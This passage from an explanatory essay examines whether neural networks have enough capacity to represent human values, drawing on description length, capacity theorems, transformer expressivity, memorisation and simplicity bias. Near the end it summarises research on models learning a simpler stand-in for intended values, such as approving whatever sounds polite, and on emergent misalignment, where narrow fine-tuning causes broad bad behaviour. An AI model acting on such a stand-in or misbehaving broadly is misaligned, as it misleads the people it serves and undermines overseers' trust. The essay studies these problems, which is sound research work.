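where H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. For one error in ten, H(e) is the 0.47 bits of the loaded coin, so about 530,000 bits are enough. One error in a hundred takes about 919,000.

Real judgements have patterns, so a description can get many of them right with far fewer words than it would need if they had none. "Don't take what belongs to someone else" answers a large share of questions about property. Lost wallets, abandoned bicycles, inheritances and emergencies each need further clauses, and each clause covers fewer cases than the rule. Further gains in accuracy therefore add more length as the remaining cases get rarer. Everyday morality can have a short description even if a description of everything people care about would be vast.

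Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, allows for error in a theorem about communication. In the theorem, a group of agents, including humans, must approximately agree on a set of objectives, with only a small probability of failure. Nayebi proves that with enough agents or objectives, reaching agreement requires communication that no amount of computing power or rationality can eliminate, and concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. The theorem concerns what agents must communicate, so it does not give a value for V, but it is a reason to choose a smaller set of objectives rather than try to capture every one.

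People disagree about how accurately an AI would need to capture human values. The LessWrong wiki compares values to a telephone number, where dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person who is 90 per cent like your friend. It gives the example of a future that respects every human value except novelty, in which people might relive a single best experience forever.

Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, doubts that small errors would usually be so destructive. In the standard examples, someone writes down a list of values and forgets an item, such as consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A network that learns faces from examples also makes errors, but the faces it produces usually look like faces, and Grace expects learned values to go wrong in the same milder way. People might also be able to correct an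 AI's values over time if it does not take over suddenly.

A commenter on Grace's essay pointed out a weakness in the analogy with faces. A system that searches for whatever scores highest on its learned model of morality may exploit the model's mistakes. The highest-scoring outputs can be badly wrong even when typical ones look right. How much an error matters therefore depends on the description itself, how hard the system pursues its goals, and whether anyone can intervene.

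The telephone analogy is also flawed, because the digits of a telephone number are arbitrary and all essential, unlike knowledge about people. A doctor who has forgotten a rare side effect is still useful, but one who knows everything else and believes that large doses of strychnine cure colds is dangerous. Some errors are fatal and many are minor, so the percentage of correct bits is a poor measure of safety. In a shortest possible program, changing one bit may even ruin the entire output, because the program has no redundancy. It makes more sense to define accuracy by the resulting judgements and give disastrous mistakes more weight.

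### Dividing capacity by the estimates

Despite its limits as a comparison, the genome has a definite size of 6.2 billion bits. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model holds 2.6 to 4.6 times as much information, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model holds only a fifth to a third as much. Comparing file sizes would wrongly place the smaller model above the genome, because its nominal size is 1.2 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

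The table divides the measured capacities by each estimate of V. The last column uses 600 billion parameters, Li's estimate for GPT-4, and assumes that the rates measured on small models hold at that size.

| Estimate of V | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 600 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constrained part of the genome, 83 MB | 1.8–3.3 times | 24–43 times | 1,800–3,300 times |
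| Zookeeping or parenting books, 100 MB | 1.5–2.7 times | 20–36 times | 1,500–2,700 times |
| Working genome and ten years of speech, 300 MB | 0.5–0.9 times | 7–12 times | 500–900 times |
| Whole genome, 775 MB | 0.2–0.35 times | 2.6–4.6 times | 190–350 times |
| Illustrated library of 10,000 books, 1 TB | under 0.001 times | 0.002–0.004 times | 0.15–0.27 times |

The smallest model exceeds some estimates but not others. For example, it exceeds the estimate based on the constrained part of the genome but not the one based on the whole genome. The 8-billion-parameter model exceeds every estimate except the library.

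The commenter said GPT-4 was 1,000 times bigger than the genome. A model would need about 390 billion parameters to hold 1,000 times as much information as the genome if all 16 bits of each parameter held information. At measured capacities, it would need 1.7 trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each, or 3.1 trillion at 2 bits each. Li's range for GPT-4 is roughly 200 billion to 2 trillion parameters, so the commenter's ratio is plausible for the size of the file but probably too high for the information in it. With 600 billion parameters, GPT-4 would still hold at least 190 times as much information as the genome.

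## What enough capacity proves about representation

By the measured rates, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold 2.6 to 4.6 times as much information as the human genome. The third step of the size argument infers from a surplus like this that some setting of the parameters represents human values. But a surplus doesn't guarantee that such a setting exists, even though too few bits can rule one out.

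### Counting the functions a network can compute

A network whose parameters take up 3 bits has 2³ = 8 possible parameter settings. Each setting produces one function, so the network can compute at most 8 functions. Two yes-or-no features have four combinations, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label all four as good or bad. So there are at least 8 labelings that the network cannot compute.

A network whose parameters take B bits can compute at most 2ᴮ functions. The true number is lower if several parameter settings compute the same function. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) points out that counting parameters therefore overestimates a model's information content.

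Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, turn this count into a theorem. Suppose one architecture can compute every function in some family, given the right parameters. Then for almost every function in the family, the parameters take at least

log₂(number of functions in the family) bits.

The proof holds however the network uses its parameters. The word "almost" is needed because an architecture can reserve short settings for a few functions. There are few short settings, so in a family of 2ᵏ functions, fewer than one in a thousand can have a setting shorter than k − 10 bits.

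A second version of the theorem allows for mistakes. If all the functions in a family agree except on a single input, a network with no parameters can match each of them on every other input. Adler and Shavit therefore count only functions that differ on enough inputs. If the network may be wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, they count functions that differ from one another on more than 10 per cent, because no single setting of the parameters can then match two of them within the allowed error.

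The theorem can be applied to networks that compute many features at once, where each feature combines two inputs, such as "someone was hurt and nobody helped". A layer of n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n of these features. For 4,096 neurons, that is roughly 1.4 million, ignoring a constant factor. The same neurons could hold distinguishable patterns for exponentially more features if they did not have to compute them. A network can therefore have room to encode far more concepts than it can work out from its inputs.

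Human values are a single target, not a family, and in principle a designer could build one particular function into an architecture with no adjustable parameters. For a single target, the limit comes from description length instead. A network's file and the program that runs it together describe the function that the network computes, so a network can represent human values exactly only if

V ≤ B + length of the program that runs the network.

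Capacity is therefore a necessary condition, but it is hard to use this inequality to rule a network out. Doing so requires using the nominal size for B, since measured storage capacities are only lower bounds on what a file can hold. It also requires a proven minimum for V, and existing estimates are upper limits or guesses. A 0.6-billion-parameter model holds less information than the genome, but it could still represent people's innate drives, because the genome's size is only an upper limit on the length of their description.

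### Why a surplus of bits is not enough

The number of bits limits how many functions a network can compute, but the architecture determines which ones. Suppose someone wants their socks to match. Let x₁ be 1 if the left sock is red and 0 if it is blue, and define x₂ the same way for the right sock. The verdict is good when x₁ = x₂ and bad otherwise. Recording the verdicts for all four combinations takes 4 bits.

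A perceptron that outputs "good" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero has three parameters, or 48 bits at 16 bits each. That is twelve times as many bits as the four verdicts need, yet no setting of the parameters produces all four. The perceptron outputs "good" for two blue socks only if b is above zero, and "bad" for both mismatched pairs only if w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both zero or less. Adding the last two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. Since b is positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must be below zero, so the perceptron wrongly outputs "bad" for two red socks.

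Adding two neurons would help, one to detect a red pair and one to detect a blue pair, with both feeding the original neuron. This network has only nine parameters. Storing the original three parameters with a million digits each would not help.

### A verdict on every combination of 1,000 features

Suppose that 1,000 yes-or-no features describe each situation, such as whether anyone was hurt, whether they had agreed to the risk and whether anyone took something that belonged to someone else. These features have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰¹. If each combination can be good or bad regardless of the others, a table of the verdicts takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits.

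Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) explain in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that a typical function of n yes-or-no inputs takes 2ⁿ bits to describe, because it has one yes-or-no output for each of the 2ⁿ input combinations. When n is greater than 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe.

Making a network larger adds few features to the complete table it could store, because each extra feature doubles the table's size. At 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model has enough bits for a complete table on 36 features, and a 600-billion-parameter model, which is 75 times larger, has enough for 43.

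Tolerating mistakes doesn't help much either. Verdicts without a pattern take 1 − H(e) bits per case, so a network that had to be right on only 51 per cent of the combinations would still need about 2⁹⁸⁸ bits for a typical table. Ranking the combinations from best to worst takes even more. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) notes that n features allow (2ⁿ)! possible rankings. Three features allow 40,320, and for 1,000 features a typical ranking takes about 1,000 times as many bits as the table of verdicts.

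A human brain has only about 10¹⁴ connections, too few to hold such a table. People's verdicts must therefore come from a much shorter structure, and the size argument depends on that structure.

*Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2013) proposes a compact format for preferences called a CP-network (conditional preference network). It records which other features affect a person's preference about each feature. For example, a diner may prefer white wine with fish and red wine with meat, whatever is for dessert. Structure like this reduces the space needed to store preferences. Suppose each of 1,000 features depends on three others. Each feature needs 8 bits for its preferences, one for every combination of the other three, and about 30 bits to name those three. The total is about 38,000 bits, or less than 5 kilobytes.

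The drawback of this saving is that a CP-network usually leaves some choices open. If the diner prefers fish to meat and cake to fruit, fish followed by cake is the best meal, but these preferences don't determine whether fish with fruit is better than meat with cake. Human values include many trade-offs of this kind, and a description that covers them needs more information, such as a weight for each feature. Using weights assumes that the features contribute separately to how good an outcome is. This is often false, since the effect of one feature can depend on another, as when being cut with a knife is bad in a street but good in an operating theatre.

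The architecture must also be able to express the structure compactly. For instance, the chance that a plan hurts nobody might be the product of the chances that each of 1,000 independent safeguards works. Lin and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ neurons to multiply n numbers. A deeper network can multiply them two at a time, using about four neurons for each multiplication. The safeguard calculation would therefore take about 4,000 neurons in the deeper network and at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in the network with one hidden layer, even though both compute the same short formula.

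Lin and colleagues argue that neural networks succeed because the functions people want them to compute are unusually simple. In physics, for example, things mostly interact with their neighbours, the same laws hold everywhere, and large objects consist of smaller ones. They expect images, sounds and text to have similarly simple structure. This gives some reason to expect the values people express in text to have it too, but the paper's theorems are about polynomials, not moral judgements.

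### How many steps one pass allows

A short description can take a long time to follow. Suppose five guests at a party keep swapping coats in pairs, and the host wants to know who left in someone else's coat. A program that tracks the swaps is a few lines long, but it has to apply each swap to the result of the one before.

A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time but needs the previous layer's output. The transformer can combine some of the swaps in parallel, but researchers expect that no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length.

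*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) made this limit precise using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Each gate computes "and", "or", "not" or a majority vote, and the number of gates may grow only as a power of the input's length. The paper proved that these circuits can simulate any transformer that stores its intermediate values with realistic precision, so such a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass.

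Computer scientists generally believe, but have not proved, that TC⁰ leaves out many problems that ordinary computers solve quickly, such as checking whether a list of if-then rules leads to a contradiction. A code of conduct made of such rules could be short enough to fit easily into a network's parameters, yet one pass might not be enough to apply it to a long case. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists as an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows as a power of the input's length.

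Adding parameters without adding layers does not remove the limit. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ even if its width and precision grow as a power of the input's length. The extra size only adds room for intermediate values. Better training would not help either, because the limit applies to every setting of the parameters. A network can therefore have many more bits than a program for human values and still have no parameter setting that runs the program in one pass.

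These results apply only to inputs that are long enough, and they do not establish how long that is. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a real transformer may solve the same problems easily when the inputs are short. The theorems therefore do not imply that a 32-layer model will fail on a moral question of a particular length.

Written reasoning loosens the limit, because the model runs each token it has written back through all its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps a slightly idealised transformer. If the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the coat swaps. If it can grow as any power of the length, the model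 can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Experiments support this. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), writing out intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks like following a series of swaps, especially for networks with few layers. A network can also gain steps without writing anything, by passing its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews proofs that these looped networks can do at least as much with a given number of repetitions as written reasoning can with the same number of steps.

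The size argument involves two kinds of network. A language model can reason at length before it answers, while a standard reward model reads an output and scores it in one pass. Even if both have the same number of parameters and store the same knowledge, the reward model may be unable to reach some verdicts that the language model can.

### Universal approximation, VC dimension and memorisation

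According to the universal approximation theorem, as stated in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. How large the network must be depends on the function and the permitted error, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network of any particular size is large enough. The size argument starts with a network of a particular size, so these limits still apply to it.

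The known guarantees that include a size are too large to be useful. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, cite a result by Yarotsky for smooth functions of d inputs. If the function has n derivatives and the permitted error is ε, a network with about

(1/ε)^(d/n) × log(1/ε)

parameters is enough. With 1,000 inputs, 10 derivatives and an error of 0.1, that is more than 10¹⁰⁰ parameters. Many functions need far fewer, but the theorem does not identify them. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) concludes that universal approximation explains little about the success of deep learning.

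The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures the capacity of a network of a given size. It is the number of points in the largest set that the network can shatter, meaning that for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some setting of the network's parameters produces those labels. A perceptron with two inputs has a VC dimension of 3. It can label three points in all eight ways if they don't lie on a line, but it cannot label any four points in all sixteen ways.

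Bartlett and colleagues studied networks with W parameters and L layers in which each neuron outputs its weighted sum, or zero if that sum is negative. They proved that the largest possible VC dimension of such a network lies between constant multiples of W × L × log(W/L) and W × L × log W. A network with ten times as many layers but the same number of parameters can therefore have a VC dimension roughly ten times as large.

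The dimension can exceed the number of parameters because the proof allows each parameter unlimited digits. One parameter can then hold many labels, which later layers extract digit by digit. For example, 0.1011 in binary stands for yes, no, yes, yes. Parameters stored on a computer have limited digits, so the counting argument applies to them. Shattering m points takes 2ᵐ different functions, so a network with 16-bit parameters can shatter at most 16 points per parameter, at any depth.

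A large VC dimension does not show that a network can represent human values. It means that the network can shatter some large set of points, or produce every possible labelling of them, while human values are a single labelling of an enormous number of situations. A network might compute that labelling without being able to shatter a large set, or might shatter a large set and still get the labelling wrong. A perceptron, for example, can shatter a set of three points but cannot compute whether two socks match.

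Other theorems concern how large a network must be to memorise one label for each of N sequences. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer can do this with about √N parameters, but not with many fewer. The number needed hardly depends on the length of the sequences. In their construction, the network turns each token into a number, averages the numbers to give each sequence its own identifier, and then looks up the label for that identifier.

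The network in this construction is very unlike a practical language model. It is only 14 units wide, and its depth grows roughly as √N, so a million labels take on the order of 1,000 layers. The proof also requires different tokens to have clearly different numerical representations. Kajitsuka and Sato note an earlier result showing that, without any minimum separation between inputs, a network needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters to memorise N arbitrary data points.

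With so few parameters, each one also needs far more digits than a real network stores. At 16 bits per parameter, a network needs at least 62,500 parameters to be able to memorise any possible set of a million labels. Even a network that has memorised every label may get the next case wrong, and people's values apply mostly to situations nobody has labelled.

### When a comparison of sizes is useful

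Comparing sizes can still rule out networks that are too small and help explain why a network fails. Suppose a developer wants a network to reproduce 100 million yes-or-no verdicts that follow no pattern, which takes 100 million bits. A network with 5 million 16-bit parameters has only 80 million bits, so it cannot reproduce most such lists exactly, though it could get up to about 97 per cent of the verdicts right.

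A network with 20 million parameters has 320 million bits, so counting bits doesn't rule out storing the verdicts, which need 100 million. But at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, ordinary training would store only 40 to 72 million bits, and the network would probably fail. An 8-billion-parameter network would have at least 160 times the storage capacity it needs. If it still got many verdicts wrong, the developer should suspect the data, the training or the number of steps before the size. Real verdicts follow patterns, so a smaller network might be enough for them.

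A small network can fail for reasons other than its size. In experiments by Basareh and colleagues, data in which some facts followed from others, such as who someone's grandmother is, at first seemed to need networks as wide as random data did. Better tuning let the networks memorise more facts, and only then did the patterns in the data reduce the width that seemed necessary.

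## What training stores in the weights

Even if some setting of a network's parameters represents human values, training has to find it. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty for mispredicting the next token, whatever the subject. If one bit of capacity improves the prediction of one token in a thousand, and another gives the same improvement for one token in a million, the first lowers the average a thousand times as much. The share of the network's capacity that goes to a subject therefore depends on how often the subject comes up in the text and how much storing information about it improves predictions when it does.

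### How often a fact must appear

The biography experiments that gave 2 bits per parameter repeated each fact 1,000 times during training. When Allen-Zhu and Li repeated each fact only 100 times, the models stored at most about 1 bit per parameter. In earlier work, the same researchers found that a model trained on biographies that always repeat word for word can learn to recite them yet answer almost no questions about the people. To answer such questions, the model needs training text that states the facts in many different sentences.

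Ordinary training text also contains much that is not worth learning, such as the serial numbers of random products. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li built datasets in which only one token in eight came from the useful biographies. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that a typical one appeared less than once during training. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model's capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. Longer training recovered much of the loss. Capacity reached a third of its junk-free level at 100 appearances when each useful fact appeared 300 times, and about three quarters of that level when each appeared 1,000 times.

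Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm, probably because a model soon learns all of it. Labelling the useful text also helped, even though the model was not told what the label meant. When every useful biography began with a special token, much as a Wikipedia page might begin with the site's address, capacity at 100 appearances fell by only a factor of 2.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, these rates give different values of N from the same file. At 2 bits per parameter, the model holds 2 GB. At 1 bit per parameter, with a 20-fold loss to junk, it holds 50 MB of useful facts, less than the 83 MB estimate for the constrained part of the genome. Labeling the useful text raises this to 500 MB.

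### Facts too rare to learn at all

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a model may devote no capacity to rare facts. They trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mix of real web text and similar biographies of 320,000 invented people. When the biographies made up a quarter of the text or less, the model could complete almost none of the facts. Accuracy began to climb steadily only when their share passed 30 per cent. Training for 16 times as long did not help. At a share of 20 per cent, accuracy stayed near zero even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times.

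The model was large enough to hold all 320,000 biographies. If each one contains about 48 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, together they take about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store 140 million bits.

Gu and colleagues compare training to filling a knapsack of fixed size with whatever has the most value for the space it takes up. Here, value means a reduction in the average loss, which is the penalty that training minimises. If a fact comes up in a fraction f of the training text, each bit spent on it lowers the average loss by about f. Web text always offers another pattern to store, but each further pattern is worth less. Researchers commonly find that the loss on web text falls as a power of the model's size. If it falls towards its minimum in proportion to 1/M^α, where M is the model's capacity, one more bit is worth an amount proportional to 1/M^(α+1).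 The model learns the fact only if f is larger than that, so

lowest frequency a model can learn ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

A larger model has room for rarer facts after storing the more valuable patterns in the web text. Gu and colleagues predicted that the rarity of the facts a model can learn would grow with its size raised to an exponent of 1.28, and they measured an exponent of 1.15. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar relationship in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 model families, using a Wikipedia page's view count to estimate how often its facts appear in web text.

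This threshold means that discarding data can help. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30 per cent of the text. Removing 44 per cent of the biographies, so that the others appeared more often, raised accuracy to about 40 per cent.

Learning a procedure also has thresholds. Gu and colleagues mixed worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points into the training data, with new numbers each time. Models learned almost nothing from the examples until either the share of examples in the data or the size of the model was large enough.

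These experiments did not test moral judgements, so applying them to values is an extrapolation. Text often mentions theft, lying and cruelty, in many wordings. It rarely discusses whether a trustee may lend a charity's money to a friend, and a model might devote little or no capacity to that judgement even if it had plenty to spare. But a model might still get the trustee case right from common patterns about trust and money, whereas an invented birthday can't be predicted from anything else in the data. The judgements most at risk are the rare ones for which common patterns give the wrong answer.

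### From stored examples to general patterns

After training models on random strings, Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token passages of real web text. To separate memorisation from general knowledge, they compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. They counted a passage as memorised to the extent that the model predicted it better than the reference did. For example, both models might predict "of America" after "the United States", but only a model that had memorised a passage could predict a stranger's phone number in it.

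Memorisation rose as the dataset grew, until the model reached its capacity. With still larger datasets, the model memorised less and got better at predicting text outside its training data. For these small models, the change happened at around 100,000 passages.

The loss on unseen text rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, peaked near that point and then fell quickly. Researchers call this pattern double descent because the full curve falls, rises and then falls again. One theory, from Morris and colleagues, is that the second fall occurs because a model that can no longer store every passage separately has to share information between passages, and the shared information generalises.

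Researchers gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether the models could complete it exactly. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training passage. Models trained on large datasets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so their correct completions came from general patterns.

A modern language model trains on far more text than it has the capacity to memorise. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has about 0.002 bits of capacity for each token. It can memorise some passages, especially repeated ones, but most of what it stores about how people judge one another has to be general patterns.

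A small dataset, by contrast, can fit entirely in the weights. Suppose a developer trains the same model on 10,000 yes-or-no verdicts about lost property. The verdicts carry at most 10,000 bits, and the model can store billions. It could learn that people should return lost property, along with the exceptions, or it could store the 10,000 answers, and either would fit the training data perfectly. A large surplus of capacity is an advantage in the size argument, but on a small dataset, such as the preference comparisons that train a reward model, it removes one source of pressure to learn the rule.

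### Networks that fit noise

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) is the classic demonstration that a network can store answers without learning a rule. The researchers assigned random labels to the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. A network with 1.65 million parameters learned the random labels with 100 per cent accuracy, but it scored about 10 per cent on new images, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 per cent in training, but it scored 86 to 89 per cent on new images. In a larger test, a network learned 95 per cent of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

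The result is unsurprising when measured in bits, because random labels for all 60,000 photographs would carry only about 200,000 bits (60,000 × log₂ 10), or an eighth of a bit per parameter. But the result undermined the usual explanation of why networks work on new data. Classical theory guarantees that performance in training predicts performance on new examples if the network can compute only a limited range of functions, as measured by its VC dimension. A network that can fit random labels can compute too wide a range of functions for the guarantee to apply.

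Regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage complicated fits, could not explain why networks do well on new images. When Zhang and colleagues switched it off, the networks did slightly worse on new images but still did well. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted the wrong labels perfectly while still learning from the correct ones, and accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew. A large network trained on human judgements could likewise fit people's careless mistakes as exactly as their considered views.

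*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews how researchers' understanding has changed since then. Other learning methods can also fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well, so the puzzle is not unique to neural networks. Double descent also appears when a network grows while its dataset stays fixed. Error on new data peaks at about the size where the network can just fit every training example, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

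One explanation is that a network at this threshold has few ways to fit the data, and they may all be erratic. A larger network has many perfect fits, including smoother ones, and training may find one of those. Spare capacity therefore allows memorisation but doesn't make it inevitable, because the result depends on which perfect fit training finds. Zhang and colleagues showed that for linear models, which only multiply inputs by adjustable numbers and add up the results, gradient descent finds the perfect fit with the smallest parameters overall.

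### The bias towards simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied this selection in small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They set the parameters at random 100 million times, without training, and recorded which function each setting computed. They estimated a function's complexity by how much its list of 128 answers could be compressed. Simple functions turned up exponentially more often than complicated ones. Many more settings compute a simple function, such as "always answer yes", than compute any particular irregular list of answers.

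They then trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and one picked at random from these would do no better than chance on the other half. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple. Starting the networks from more widely spread parameters weakened their bias towards simplicity, and they then did worse on simple targets. Networks did poorly on very complex targets from either starting point.

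Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that simplicity does not yet explain why networks work on new data. Classical theorems link a limited range of functions to good predictions, but the researchers know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single function. Some guarantees based on compressing a trained network come close, but they are useful only if networks that fit the data are compressible. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe a function. A preference for simple functions helps only if the patterns in the data are simple in the same language, which is an assumption about the data.

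### The effective complexity of a trained network

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how complex a trained network is. Suppose a model has two parameters and a lowest-loss setting. If the loss rises in every direction from that setting, like the sides of a bowl, a description of the setting has to specify both parameters. If the second parameter has no effect, the low-loss settings form a valley, and the description can leave that parameter out. To specify a setting whose loss is within ε of the lowest takes about

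λ log₂(1/ε) bits,

where λ, the local learning coefficient, is 1 for the bowl and ½ for the valley. If ε is 1/256, the bowl takes 8 bits and the valley takes 4. For a model shaped like a bowl in every direction, λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks have many valleys, so their λ can be much smaller.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used this coefficient to connect singular learning theory with minimum description length. Singular learning theory studies models with valleys in their loss. Minimum description length scores a model by the total length of a message that describes the model and then uses it to encode the data. They proved that, for n examples from a source the model can represent exactly, some message of this kind is only about λ log n longer than the ideal length.

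They tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They took models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and rounded the parameters more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a larger estimated λ tolerated less rounding. Over much of training, the relationship was almost linear, and a straight line explained 98 per cent of the variation. Later copies had a larger estimated λ, so the models became more complex during training while their number of parameters stayed the same.

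The true coefficients of large transformers are unknown, and estimates of them depend on the method's settings. Even an exact coefficient would measure how much detail the network's solution needs without identifying what the detail is about. A network could have the same λ whether it had learned subtle moral distinctions or equally intricate football statistics.

### Intended values or a simpler stand-in

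A bias towards simplicity favours a general rule over thousands of stored answers, but it can also favour a crude rule over an accurate one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that this bias could work against alignment. The intended values may require many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a simpler rule, such as approving of whatever sounds polite and confident, might agree with them on most of the training data.

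Their argument uses a Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting of the parameters by how well it fits the data. Leaving out smaller terms, such a learner prefers the stand-in as long as

n / ln n < c / d,

where n is the number of training examples, c is how much larger λ is for the intended values than for the stand-in, and d is the stand-in's extra loss per example. If c is 1,000 and d is 0.01, the learner prefers the stand-in until it has seen about 1.4 million examples. If the cases that expose the stand-in are a hundred times rarer, d is 0.0001 and the change takes about 190 million examples. If the data contain no such cases, d is zero and the learner prefers the stand-in however many examples it sees.

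Real training uses gradient descent and may not follow this formula. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which it behaved similarly. A transformer first approached a simpler solution, then moved to a more complex one that fit the training data better. The early preference for simplicity was helpful there because the simpler solution was the general rule and the complex one was memorisation. The results from Mingard and colleagues are less reassuring because, in their networks with a strong bias, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target. A network with seven inputs is very different from a language model, but this kind of error would produce a stand-in.

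Language models show a related effect called emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of examples leads to bad behaviour on many unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn one such dataset without misbehaving on other topics. They found no strong case in which a model fit the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This would make sense if misbehaving everywhere were a simpler change than misbehaving on one topic, but they did not measure complexity.

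The same study found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. What a model has already learned therefore seems to affect how the effects of new training spread, and it may also affect which solution is simpler. A rule that would take millions of bits to represent in a new network could be a small change for a model that already has the concepts the rule uses. Training could then favour the intended values if the model already represents them well, or a stand-in if the model represents the stand-in more directly.

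## How much must be added to a pretrained model

The description length of human values, V, assumes no prior knowledge, so it includes the information needed to specify what a person is and what ordinary words mean. A pretrained model already contains much of this information, and further training only has to supply the rest. Conditional description length measures how much is left to supply. It is the length of the shortest program that produces one object when given another as input. For example, a pastry chef can make crème pâtissière given only the name, while someone who has never cooked needs a page of instructions.

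For human values, the resource taken as given could be a library or a pretrained model. One participant in the alignment debates noted that specifying human values would take far less information if a snapshot of the internet were already available. Another suggested replacing much of the description with a bibliography of trusted books, plus a program that links the words in them to an AI's concepts. At 100 characters per entry, a bibliography of 10,000 books takes 1 MB, while the books contain about 30 GB of text.

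### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training, or post-training, mainly teaches it the format and style in which to respond. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their evidence was that a pretrained model could learn to follow instructions well from 1,000 examples. Other researchers got similar results by changing under 1 per cent of a model's parameters, or by writing a careful prompt and changing none.

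Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more training than this. The dispute was hard to settle because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "abilities" precisely. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed a definition in bits. They call a model "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned", to avoid suggesting alignment in the AI safety sense.

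In their definition, a task T consists of the possible inputs, the probability of each input and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance d is

C(T at d) = length of the shortest program that scores at least d on T,

and the conditional version is

C(T at d | model) = length of the shortest such program that can use the model's parameters for free.

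Suppose the task is to solve 90 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. Without a model, the program has to include everything needed to understand English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. With a model, the program may only need to get the model to write out its working. The difference in length between the two programs is the amount of information the model contains about the task. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks are complex on their own but simple given a pretrained model.

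### Three ways to write a short program

No method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short ones and measured their length. Each program consists of a Python script and some stored data. They did not count the model or standard software libraries.

Some programs store training examples, train the model on them when run, and then use the trained model to answer questions. The model also helps compress the examples, since text it predicts well takes very few bits to record.

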